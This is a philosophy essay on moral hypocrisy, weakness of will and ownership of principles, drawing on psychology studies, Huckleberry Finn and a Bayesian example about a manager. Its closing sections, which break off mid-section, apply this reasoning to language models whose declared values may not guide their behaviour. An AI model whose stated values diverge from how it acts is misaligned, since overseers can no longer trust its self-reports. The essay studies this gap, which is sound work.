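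Batson proposed that the cheats avoided comparing what they did with the standard they had accepted. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999) tested this by putting a mirror in the room, since seeing themselves makes people more aware of their own conduct. With the mirror there, people who tossed the coin abided by it. But when nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror led people to adjust the standard to fit their conduct. Four participants said that the most moral thing was to give oneself the better task, and five said that no way of dividing the tasks was morally right.

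A rating of 5.56 is only just above the middle of the scale, so the people who cheated didn't think especially well of themselves. They may also have cared more about what the experimenters would think than about what they thought of themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which reports three studies with 256 participants, favours that explanation. In one of the studies, people let a coin decide how to share out money only if they could fudge the result. Someone who makes sure in advance that she can cheat probably isn't deceiving herself about it.

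Other results suggest that some participants meant to be fair and then gave in. Batson and Thompson discuss a version in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001) in which participants could ask the experimenter to toss the coin, which left them no chance to cheat. According to Sie, 80 per cent of those who chose to use a coin asked the experimenter to toss it. When the dull task also threatened mild but uncomfortable electric shocks, only 25 per cent did, and half of all participants just gave themselves the better task. Batson and Thompson call this overpowered integrity. It looks like ordinary temptation, although dropping a standard as soon as it becomes hard to keep might also mean that the person never held it very firmly.

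Sie doubts that the participants broke any principle they really held. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help a stranger pick up her groceries, and who both see a valuable bracelet on the ground. It would be awkward for one of them just to grab it. But if one person arrives first and finds the bracelet, few people think she owes the next arrival a coin toss. Batson's participants also came first by luck, and they never met the other person. They may have called an equal chance the most moral option because it would be generous, without thinking they had to offer it. On this reading, they were confused about what they accepted as a requirement, and so influenced by the word "moral" that some cheated to seem to comply. This would also be a failure of self-knowledge, but a different one from the failure Batson describes.

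The early groups were small, and larger ones cheated less. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) reports three online studies in which 1,151 people could assign themselves a shorter task or toss a coin. In the two studies where people used their own coins, 68 and 69 per cent of those who chose to toss reported winning the shorter task. If the coins were fair, a little under four in ten of those who lost the toss must have lied about it, compared with about four in five in Batson's group of ten. Most of the losers in these two studies therefore seem to have accepted twenty minutes of arithmetic when nobody could have caught them lying. In the remaining study, which used a computerised randomizer, 88 per cent of those who chose to toss reported winning.

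Together, the coin studies are better evidence of temptation than of self-ignorance. They show that many people care more about getting credit for fairness than about being fair, at least when little is at stake. The only sign that the cheats misunderstood themselves is their slightly higher opinion of their own conduct, and because this is an average, it can't show which of them did.

### Ethics professors at dinner

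Professors of ethics have thought for years about what is right. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust questioned 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, giving to charity, and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also check what the professors did.

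The ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions. For example, 60 per cent of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other departments. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their last evening meal. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, a 2011 draft, reports that ethicists did not behave significantly better on any issue. Their conduct matched their opinions more closely than other professors' did on voting, and less closely on charity. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, the researchers' 2016 review of their own work, concludes that ethicists were neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on their expressed moral attitudes.

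Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues, and on some they had more lenient opinions. Vegetarianism was an exception, as ethicists had stricter opinions about it and reported behaving accordingly.

A professor who calls eating meat wrong and then orders lamb has usually not misunderstood herself, since she probably knows what she ordered. She may have given in to temptation, or she may hold the principle weakly, as one consideration among many. Calling an act "morally bad" on a questionnaire also doesn't mean judging that, all things considered, one ought never to do it. Like the manager with the gas leak, a professor may judge it best to do something she thinks bad. The questionnaire did not measure anyone's better judgment,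 so the results can't show how much of this behavior was akrasia.

The emails provide better evidence of self-ignorance. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors three messages that looked like queries from students, and counted the replies. A large majority of the professors had claimed in a survey to answer at least 95 per cent of such messages, but their claims were at best weakly related to whether they answered these three. Professors who thought it worse to ignore students also said they answered more reliably, but their view was not significantly related to whether they replied. Three emails are a very small sample of anyone's conduct, and some professors may have exaggerated in the survey. Still, some of them seem to have judged how often they replied partly by how often they thought a professor *should* reply.

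In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see these findings as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much influence on conduct. The comparison between professions is only indirect evidence against that view, since nobody knows how the ethicists would have behaved if they had become chemists. Perhaps people who find it hard to live decently are more likely to study ethics, and studying it improves their conduct somewhat. But if studying ethics had a large effect on conduct, and nothing offset it, the effect would probably have appeared in at least one of the eight issues.

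### What Anna could find out

The image-conscious Anna can't find out much by asking herself whether she really cares, because she will answer yes, with feeling. In the park study, people with strong moral convictions were no better than others at noticing that somebody had reversed their answers.

A record of what she does would be more useful, especially if it included occasions when being kind and looking good required different actions. Suppose she looks back over ten Mondays and finds that she read the list aloud at all four meetings the director attended, and at only one of the other six. From the record alone, anyone could suspect that the director's presence affects what she does. But she may just get nervous when he is there, or he may come only in bad weeks, when there are more mistakes to discuss. She could test the first explanation by noticing whether nerves also make her short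 with people in front of important customers, and the second by counting the mistakes.

Anna could also write down in advance what she expects to do. Sie mentions research in which people predicted their own conduct much better when they were asked both what they would do in an ideal world and what they would actually do. Anna's usual answer, "of course I'd take him aside", may be an honest answer to the first question. If she asked herself the second on Friday, with the director's visit in her diary, she might already feel uncomfortable.

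The offer to let the experimenter toss the coin suggests a harder test. Every week, before either of them knew who was coming to the meeting, Anna could give the list to a colleague and let him decide how to raise the mistakes. She would lose nothing by this if she only wanted her staff to be treated decently, so a wish to keep the decision suggests that she may want something else as well, even if she can think of good reasons for keeping it.

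Her staff already know some of what she is trying to find out. They have seen her face when the director walks in, though they can't hear her inner speech, and they have less reason than she does to think well of her. But they also have reasons to be polite to her, so she would get a better answer by asking them anonymously when she is considerate than by asking them directly whether she is.

None of this would satisfy Kant. If Anna gives up the list and stays kind when the director is away, she may still be doing it to admire herself, and she can always suspect another motive behind any she finds. But that suspicion applies equally to everybody, so it can't distinguish her from a manager who cares. Reliably behaving differently when people are watching would distinguish her, and she can check whether she does.

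If the record is as bad as it could be, Anna might say, "So I only care about how I look", as if she were describing a neighbour. Moran would point out that she hasn't answered whether it matters that the man's hands shake, and that the record can't settle this because it only shows what has moved her up to now. If she thinks about him and decides that it does matter, she may well state her principle in the same words she has always used with new colleagues. But she would now know that she is likely to break it when the director visits, and could ask somebody else to chair the meeting.

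## Whether a broken principle was ever one's own

If Anna decides that the man's shaking hands do matter, a sceptical colleague may still say that her rule was never really hers. He could mean that she never believed it was wrong to humiliate people, or that she believed it but the belief was somehow not part of her. The second complaint is about ownership, the relation that makes a principle or motive a person's own and not just something present in her.

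Belief and ownership can each exist without the other. A recruit may believe that surrender is shameful because officers he trusts have told him so, although the belief has never mattered to him. And a man can be devoted to his home town without believing that it is better than other towns. Schwitzgebel would add that there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Anna believes her rule, but even a clear answer would not settle whether the rule is her own.

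### Wanting one motive to win

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of ownership in his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The first hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. When he takes the drug, the craving that moves him is in a sense not his own, because he has sided against it. The second is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded, so it is his own.

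The angry Anna resembles the first addict, except that she can stop. On Frankfurt's account, the rule is hers even while she reads from the list, if she wants her concern for her staff, rather than her temper, to determine what she does.

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that wanting to be moved by a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should count as Anna's own any more than her wish to hurt somebody does. She might also have a desire about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) that the series can stop when a person makes up her mind without reservation. Similarly, someone checking a sum can stop without being arbitrary once she is confident that checking again would give the same answer.

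Wang Yangming's wholehearted person has no competing inclinations, but Frankfurt's may be furious and tempted, as long as she has no doubt about which side she is on. If Anna half enjoys being a feared manager, and half wants to go on enjoying it, she isn't wholehearted, and Frankfurt couldn't say that either the rule or the enjoyment is fully hers.

Watson himself distinguished what a person values from what she merely wants. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face. Neither need think there is anything good about doing so. Watson thought a person's own view is what she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as a good and defensible life. The angry Anna is like a squash player who does swing the racket. She would defend her rule on both Sunday and Tuesday,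 so the rule is her own, unlike the outburst.

Both accounts work well for her, but less well for the Anna who took her principle from a training course. If someone asked her in a cool moment what makes a good manager, she would repeat the trainers' sentence and stand by it without reservation, because she has never thought of anything that might make her doubt it. The accounts also don't help much with the image-conscious Anna. Watson rightly excludes self-deception, but that means nobody can apply his test by asking her.

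In 1987 Watson also conceded that someone can throw herself into something for the fun or thrill of it, without compunction, even though she doesn't judge it best. If so, what a person judges good and what she is really committed to can differ even when she is calm.

### What a person notices and minds

Other philosophers base ownership on what people care about. Agnieszka Jaworska, in "Caring and Internality" (2007), treats caring as a pattern of emotions directed at something over time. Someone who cares about a sick friend worries when his test results are late, is relieved when they are good, and notices when he looks tired. She can care about him without ever asking herself whether she approves of these reactions. Small children care about people, although they are too young to endorse some of their desires and reject others.

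This gives a clearer answer about the image-conscious Anna. In the meeting she watches the director's face and not the engineer's hands. She is anxious before the director's visits and relieved after them, and she could not say how the engineer took it. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly describes a similar figure, Flaubert's Madame Bovary. After an affair and a long illness, Bovary sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but she loses interest in good works as soon as she has a new lover. Arpaly compares her to a romantic who is in love with love. Bovary wants to be moral, and may even do good deeds because they are moral, but she is drawn to the romance of being moral.

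Caring also comes in degrees, which the other accounts tend to obscure. Arpaly's example is Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book but doesn't go to the post office because it is freezing outside and she wants to finish writing her novel before her birthday. She feels guilty, and she wouldn't commit a serious breach of trust. She cares about keeping promises, but not very much. A manager who reads out the list whenever she is tired may be like Mary. If so, it would be an exaggeration to say that the rule was never hers, because she does hold it but doesn't give it much weight.

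Arpaly distinguishes people like Mary from those who don't perceive what is at stake. The difference is like that between a man who sees that his clothes clash and doesn't mind, and a man who can't see that they clash. The Anna from the teasing family is like the second man. Her emotions can't be evidence about whether she minds humiliating people until she notices that she is doing it.

### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

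The accounts disagree most sharply about Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, who has been helping Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, Jim's legal owner, who has never done him any harm. When Jim says that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

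As Huck sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Then two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them but can't get the words out. He calls himself weak, without "the spunk of a rabbit", and tells them the man is white.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy. He points out that all the *reasons* are on the side of conscience. Huck considers Miss Watson's rights, his own part in the escape, and the stranger who owns Jim's children, and has only feelings to set against them. He doesn't reflect that friendship has claims too, or that nobody can own a person, and simply fails to do what he thinks right.

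Huck sides with his conscience and regards his sympathy as a weakness. Frankfurt and Watson therefore seem committed to saying that the principle that he should turn Jim in is his own and that his kindness is something that overcame him, though most readers want to say the reverse.

Arpaly defends those readers. She thinks Huck's reluctance comes largely from what he has noticed on the raft. Jim talks like him, shares his superstitions and knows about as much as he does. Huck even apologises to Jim, which was almost unthinkable for a white boy in his society. He has come to perceive Jim as a person, though he never concludes that Jim is one. Since Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him, Huck acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) she develops the general view that a person's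 deliberate conclusions have no more authority than the rest of their mind, either in showing what they are like or in settling what it would be rational for them to do.

She contrasts Huck with Ron, an extremist who thinks that killing is generally fine but that a Jew must not kill a Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish. He does the right thing because he believes it is right, but he deserves no credit, since Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her.

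Twain's Huck may not be the boy Arpaly describes. Twain said that in this part of the book a sound heart collides with a deformed conscience and conscience loses, which fits her reading. But Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's, and that the end of the novel makes this especially clear. There Jim is locked in a hut, and Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate games when he could simply help Jim escape. A boy who had fully perceived Jim as a person would surely have objected more. Arpaly has answered that her argument doesn't depend on getting Twain right. She is correct, since a boy like the one she describes could exist.

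Her argument shows that the better motive was Huck's own and that he deserves praise for acting on it, but it leaves open whether the bad principle was also his. He feels guilty when he thinks of Miss Watson, relieved when he resolves to report Jim, and low after lying to protect him. If emotions show what a person cares about, then Huck cares about property and gratitude as well as about Jim, and the bad principle seems to have been his own too.

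Huck's counterpart is the Anna who came back from a seminar believing in public shaming but couldn't bring herself to read out the list. A friend might say that the new rule was never really hers. That is plausible if she picked it up last week, but much less so if she had worked by it for ten years and felt ashamed of failing to follow it.

### Emily and her doctorate

If professed principles have no special authority, going against one may not be a mistake in reasoning. Arpaly argued for this in a 2000 paper with the example of Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the programme, she becomes restless and sad and finds it hard to work. She has good reasons to feel this way. The research doesn't use her talents and requires others she lacks, and the students who are happy there are nothing like her. She registers all this but leaves it out when she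 deliberates about her future. One day she quits on impulse, calls herself lazy and irrational, and feels a relief she can't explain.

Arpaly thinks that Emily is more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying, because her feelings respond to her reasons better than her deliberation does. In a passage from *Unprincipled Virtue* quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly says that a person who follows her best judgment is sometimes significantly irrational, when going against it would have made her only trivially so. *acting rationally* (2019) reports that Arpaly expressly declines to advise anyone to act against their best judgment. Nobody could follow such advice anyway, since a person who took it would have changed her judgment about what to do.

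The obvious reply is that Emily still reasoned badly, because she drew a conclusion about what to do and then acted against it, even if the result was lucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alison McIntyre, who had defended akratic people in earlier work, partly accepted this in 2006. She criticised that work for equating what is rational with what a person has most reason to do, and for neglecting how the person comes to do it.

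Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, makes the reply more exact. There are two ways to state the rule that people should do what they judge they ought to do:

- If you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires that you intend to do it.
- Rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

They look almost the same, but the first obliges anyone who reaches a foolish verdict to carry it out. The second rules out only the *combination* of making the judgment and not intending to act on it. Emily can avoid that combination either by intending to stay in the programme or by no longer judging that she ought to stay. Hinchman thinks Arpaly overlooks the second option because she treats Emily's judgment as fixed and asks only whether Emily should follow it.

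Hinchman adds that Emily may give up her judgment *because* she can't commit to it. This counts as reasoning if her reluctance gives her good grounds to mistrust the judgment. Giving it up out of forgetfulness, confusion or perverse rebellion against herself would not count. So Emily's months of misery ought to make her reconsider. Until she does, she is incoherent, and Hinchman denies that such incoherence is ever rational.

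This seems right, and it is compatible with most of Arpaly's view. As Arpaly says, Emily's feelings were a better guide than her conclusion, but Emily would have reasoned better if she had let them change it. The same is true of Huck, who never considers that his failure to report Jim might count against the rule about property. Bennett notices that back on the raft Huck instead gives up on morality altogether, because he can't imagine any morality except the one he was taught. The angry Anna has less to learn from her reluctance to put the list away. She knows it comes from her temper, which gives her no reason to distrust a rule against humiliation.

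Both sides in this debate can accept that Emily really believed in her doctorate. She had planned for it for years, but she was wrong about what would suit her.

### How observers find the true self

Readers who feel sure that Huck's kindness is the real Huck may want to know how people generally make such judgments. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this in "Value Judgments and the True Self". Participants read about somebody unlike them in almost every way whose behaviour had become morally better or worse, such as a father who started or stopped looking after his children. They then said whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, the deepest and most essential part of him, or from a more superficial self.

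They saw the true self much more often in changes for the better. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, by Lee and Feldman, reports that in the first study, of about 130 people, the kind of change accounted for 39 per cent of the relevant variation in their choices (a partial eta squared of .39), or 33 per cent when they answered on a scale. These are very large effects. When Lee and Feldman repeated the study online with 803 Americans, the figures fell to 20 and 22 per cent, which is still large.

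The second study had about 200 participants and used changes that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently. Each group tended to see the changes it approved of as reflecting the true self. This effect was small in the original study, at 4 per cent, with a margin of error extending to zero, and 35 per cent in the replication. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and let people describe themselves as independents, but the effect was in the same direction.

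The remaining study bears directly on the dispute between Frankfurt and Arpaly. It drew on a real kind of conflict, like that of Mark Pierpont, whom Practical Ethics discusses. Pierpont had homosexual desires and belonged to a church that had taught him to condemn them. Philosophers have mostly located the true self in a person's considered values, which in his case were the church's, while members of the public tended to choose his desires. Newman and colleagues found that people place the true self on whichever side they think is good, whether that side is a belief or a feeling, so the public's choice need not reflect a general preference for feelings over principles.

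*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, a later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, reports this tendency across cultures and even among misanthropes. The tendency also affects judgments that don't mention a true self. In five experiments reported in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) found that it changed what observers thought a person valued and whether they thought she had shown weakness of will.

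The observers may still be right. Most people may really be decent underneath, or "true self" may partly mean "best self" in ordinary English. But when someone dislikes a principle, their judgment that it was never really another person's own is weak evidence that it wasn't. A useful check is to imagine a person with the same psychology but a principle of the opposite moral character, and see whether the judgment changes.

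Bennett gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the murder of millions of Jews and told his generals that they must carry it out and still remain decent men. Himmler spoke of it as a great burden and suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a division within him. Bennett takes this to be a conflict between sympathy and a wicked morality, in which the morality won. Hardly anyone would say that Himmler's nausea shows his principles were never his own. But if one of his guards, with the same principles and the same nausea, had been unable to fire, many people would say that the guard's humanity was his real self and that he had only absorbed the ideology. That may be true of the guard, but his nausea can't show it, because Himmler had the same nausea.

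### Five people who did not do as they said

Real cases are harder to judge than invented ones, because nobody can stipulate what the person was thinking. In *Against Better Judgment*, McKearney and Evans introduce several from anthropologists' fieldwork and complain that their discipline has almost always explained such cases away. To show respect for people, anthropologists look for a hidden judgment that fits the puzzling behaviour. "It was never really her principle" is an explanation of this kind, because it makes the person consistent by denying that she held the principle she broke.

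In Nepal, members of a low-ranking caste believe that caste discrimination is always wrong, but they discriminate against the caste closest to them. Some of them may never have objected to discrimination, only to being its victims. But the philosopher Amélie Rorty suggested that akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, can be endemic. When a whole group does it, the cause may lie in the group's social conditions, much as widespread bronchitis may point to bad air. If a family would lose its standing by eating with neighbours from that caste, its members could hold the principle and still break it every day. How they act where nobody from the village can see them would be better evidence of whether they hold it than how they act at home.

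A Muslim woman in Indonesia asked a hypnotherapist to help her become more pious, and made sexual advances to him when she woke from the treatment. A secular reader may conclude that piety was imposed on her and that the advances showed what she really wanted. A devout reader may see a sincere woman in a moment of weakness. Each would be using their own values to decide which was her true self, as participants in the true-self studies did. The facts slightly favour the devout reader, because she sought the treatment herself, and people seldom seek help to follow a principle that means nothing to them. It is also unclear how freely she was acting just after hypnosis.

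In one of the two cases from the United States, a man resolved to overcome his addiction and went back to drugs almost immediately. In the other, a young woman with a diagnosed eating disorder resolved to stay healthy and then didn't eat for days. The addiction and the eating disorder explain these breaches at least as well as insincerity does. The speed of the man's relapse doesn't show that he never meant his resolution, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict would relapse just as fast.

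In the last case, a man in the Ecuadorian Amazon declared that drinking alcohol was immoral, then hosted a drinking party for the whole village the next day and became extremely drunk. McKearney and Evans place his people, the Runa, among societies where such inconsistencies may attract little attention. They also mention Melanesian societies where people refuse, at least in public, to speculate about what others are thinking, and where ethnographers have found almost no promising. In such a society, a man who declares that drinking is wrong may not be telling anybody what he will do, and nobody will hold him to it.

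So his lack of concern may show that his declaration was never a commitment of the kind Anna makes to new colleagues. It doesn't show that he was lying or that he had no such belief. McKearney and Evans say that few societies show these features in an extreme form, and that most people hold one another to their words in some settings and not in others. Anna's office may be less different from the Amazon than it looks. If everybody there knows that managers say the sentence about humiliation in the first week, an observer can learn less about her from her calm on Monday afternoon than if the staff had taken her at her word.

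### Never held, or held and lost

One breach can't show that a principle was never a person's own. On every account of ownership discussed here, someone can own a principle and still act against it once because of another motive. A breach sometimes prompts a revealing remark, as when Anna is asked about the list and says, "oh, I only tell the new people that". But then the remark, not the breach, counts against her having owned the principle, and she might have made it without reading anything out.

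A pattern of breaches is better evidence than a single breach, but the Nepalese villagers, the addict and the Anna who doesn't see the harm all have a pattern too. The important question is whether some other aim predicts when the person keeps the principle, as the wish to impress the director does for the image-conscious Anna. If a manager breaks her rule only when she is exhausted, and otherwise keeps it even to her own disadvantage, there is a much better case that the rule is her own.

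A lack of concern counts for more than either, provided she knows she has broken the rule and lives among people who expect her to keep it. Regret suggests that she still has the aim, so a lack of regret suggests that she doesn't have it now, though she may have had it before. Cyrus, the meat-eater in Hartford's example, was once wretched about every lapse but ended up quite comfortable, and anyone who met him only at the end would think he had never cared.

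People do lose principles they really held. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In a poem about a man choking to death in a gas attack, Owen calls it a lie that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett admits that he can't document the change in detail, but he thinks experience can make a person unable to go on holding a principle. Nobody would infer from the poem that Owen had never believed what he came to call a lie, and he could say what had changed his mind.

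People can say they have given up a principle and still hold it. After lying to the slave-hunters, Huck announces that from now on he will do whatever comes handiest. Later in the novel, he writes to tell Miss Watson where Jim is and feels washed clean of sin. He then tears up the letter, believing he will go to hell for it, which shows that he is as afraid as ever of breaking the principle he thought he had dropped.

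Most people who lose a principle cannot point to an event as dramatic as a battle. Suppose that in her first two years as a manager Anna stayed late every Monday to speak to people one at a time about their mistakes. She argued with her own boss about it and once refused to circulate a ranking of the staff, although no training course had taught her that rankings could humiliate people. Then the team grew, she had less time in the evenings, and she began to read the mistakes out in front of everyone. Today she does so without a qualm, and still repeats the principle to new colleagues out of habit. She is now hard to tell apart from the Anna who just took the principle from her trainers. But the Anna who stayed late did hold the principle before she lost it, because she made sacrifices for it and used it to decide a case that nobody had decided for her.

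Saying that a principle was *never* Anna's is a claim about her whole history, and a colleague who joined the team last year has seen very little of it. Anna has seen all of it, but her account may be unreliable too. If someone confronts her with the list, she may find it easier to say "I suppose I never really believed it" than to say that she used to believe it and let it go.

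## What declared values show about real goals

A colleague who joined last year can't wait until he knows Anna's whole history. He has heard her tell new people never to humiliate their staff, he has sat through one Monday meeting, and he has to decide whether to put a nervous trainee on her team. He wants to know what will guide her next month. Her words and her breach are both evidence about that, and he can weigh them by asking how likely each would be under different explanations:

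- **A:** she holds the principle and understands it, but sometimes gives way, like the angry Anna.
- **B:** she holds it but only partly understands what it requires, like the unseeing Anna.
- **C:** she professes it sincerely, but it doesn't guide her. The image-conscious Anna belongs here, and so does the borrowing Anna if her sentence has never affected anything she does.

All three kinds of Anna say the same sentence to new colleagues, so hearing it again doesn't help him choose between them.

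### Observations that separate the explanations

He could start with the timing of the breaches. If Anna understands her rule but sometimes gives in to pressure, she should break it when she is under strain, such as after a missed deadline or a bad night. If she reads out mistakes as calmly as she reads out routine notices, this explanation becomes much less likely. He should also note who is in the room, because if Anna is protecting her image, her breaches will depend on when the director visits rather than on her temper.

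He could also ask her to judge new cases, such as whether it is humiliating to pin up a ranking of the staff or to list someone's errors in a level voice. Cases about other managers are preferable because she then has no conduct of her own to defend. Under A she sorts the cases well, while under B she recognises loud humiliation but misses the quiet kind. This test cannot distinguish A from C, because someone can sort cases perfectly without caring about them, as the amoralist Ruth does.

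The most useful observation is what Anna does after somebody shows her the problem. Suppose the colleague tells her about the man whose hands shake. Under B, she has just learned that her own rule forbids the readings, so she has a reason to stop everywhere. Under C, she has a reason to stop only where stopping will improve her reputation. To tell B from C, the colleague needs to know how she behaves when she thinks nobody who matters to her will find out, for instance on a call with two contractors who leave on Friday. He could ask the contractors afterwards. Under A, she learns less from him because she already knew, but the conversation may prompt her to take precautions, such as emailing the list before the meeting.

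### An example with invented numbers

The numbers here are invented to show the method. Before the meeting, the colleague gives A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each. For each piece of evidence, he estimates how likely it would be under each explanation. He then uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities, multiplying each one by the matching estimate and dividing by the total so that they add up to 1.

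| | A: gives way | B: partly understands | C: not guided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a breach | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **After the breach** | **0.27** | **0.33** | **0.40** |
| Chance that a breach comes without temptation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **After learning that it did** | **0.06** | **0.47** | **0.47** |
| Chance that she changes unobserved once shown | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
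| **After learning that she did** | **0.09** | **0.81** | **0.10** |

For the breach, the products are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. They add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40.

He then learns that Anna was calm that morning and had nothing to gain from the reading. Without rounding in between, the products are 0.027, 0.200 and 0.200, which add up to 0.427. Dividing each product by this total gives 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47.

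Finally, he tells her about the shaking hands and hears a month later that she has stopped, even on calls with departing contractors. The products are 0.044, 0.375 and 0.047, which add up to 0.466. Dividing each by that total gives 0.09, 0.81 and 0.10.

The breach alone did little to distinguish the three kinds of Anna, because all of them break the rule fairly often. C became the most likely explanation, but only at 0.40, and A still had better than one chance in four. Hare's view that conduct reveals a person's principles is therefore of little help with a single breach. If the colleague had learned instead that she was furious that morning, the probabilities would have been 0.42, 0.23 and 0.35, close to where he started. He learned far more from the change in private, which was eight times as likely under B as under C. Had she carried on reading out mistakes in private, C would have risen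 to 0.79.

The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given each explanation, meaning that once we suppose Anna is of a particular kind, what he learned earlier doesn't change the probability of what he learns later. This may be false in the last step, because a woman who understands her rule and breaks it without temptation is an unusual case of A, so 0.7 may be too high for her. The error would hardly matter here, because lowering 0.7 to 0.4 raises the probability of B only from 0.81 to 0.84.

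Treating ten similar breaches as separate evidence would raise C from 0.30 to 0.86 and lower A from 0.40 to about 0.001. But if one overdue project kept Anna furious for ten weeks, the breaches on those ten Mondays are closer to one observation than to ten.

The result doesn't depend heavily on the starting probabilities. A more cynical colleague who began with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would still end with B at 0.68. The larger risk is that the right explanation isn't on the list, since the results only compare the three explanations with one another. Anna might have judged that the reading was best in an emergency, like the manager with the gas leak, or she might have lost a principle she once held.

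### Statements that cost nothing to make

The same method applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and developers usually train them further to give answers people approve of. When asked about its values, a model will typically generate a fluent paragraph about honesty and care.

Anna takes some risk when she declares her values, because her colleagues can hold her to them. A model takes no such risk, and both the text it learned from and its later training favour such declarations. It would probably declare the same values whether or not anything inside it corresponded to them. If the declaration is equally likely whatever the model's real goals are, it shouldn't change our estimate of those goals, however eloquent it is.

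Anyone interested in a model's goals therefore has to compare what it says with what it does. Several recent studies attempt this.

### Declared values and chosen advice

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition, benevolence and power. To measure declared values, they asked each model to rate 40 short descriptions from a standard questionnaire on a scale from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me").

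To measure what they call enacted values, the researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Two models wrote a possible action for each value in each situation, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one post, a separated parent complains that the other parent is taking their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted about such plans, to propose a meeting about their agreement, to focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, and to remind the other parent of family traditions. The researchers also had 55 people fill in the questionnaire and answer about 110 of the questions each, and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks.

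Each model and person then had two profiles of ten numbers, one declared and one enacted. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would mean the profiles rose and fell together exactly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The difference between models and people is too small to mean much. With only ten values to compare, a single correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

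The paper's title suggests weakness of will, but the study gives little support to that explanation, because nothing in the questions tempts a model to choose one option over another. The study gives some evidence against the other explanation, that models can't tell which action expresses a value. When the researchers named a value and asked which option expressed it, four of the models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 91.3 per cent for two human experts on a sample of 50 questions.

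That seems to leave C, but the two measures may capture different things. Someone who rates tradition highly can still think a lecture on family traditions is bad advice for a quarrel about a bouncy castle. If one option is clearly more sensible than the rest, people and models will tend to choose it whatever they value. The results fit this explanation, since any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more, and the average choices of models and people also correlated at 0.99. The human answers were also noisy. When people saw the same question again with the options reordered, they gave the same answer only 69.4 per cent of the time, which limits how closely their choices could match any other measure.

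In another part of the study, the researchers told models to answer as a person who strongly holds a given value. The models were less accurate than when they were asked only to pick the option that expresses the value. The largest drop was 6.6 per cent, for Google's Gemini on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and take it as a sign that models know what a value calls for but aren't willing to act on it. A simpler explanation is that a person who strongly values achievement doesn't choose the ambitious option every time, so a model that plays her well should sometimes choose another.

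### Whether reasoning closes the gap

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used 4,941 requests for advice to test whether a model keeps closer to its stated values if it reasons before it answers. For each request, they first asked the model whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. They then had it write one reply straight away and another after four steps of written reasoning. Two other models recorded which values the replies encouraged or discouraged.

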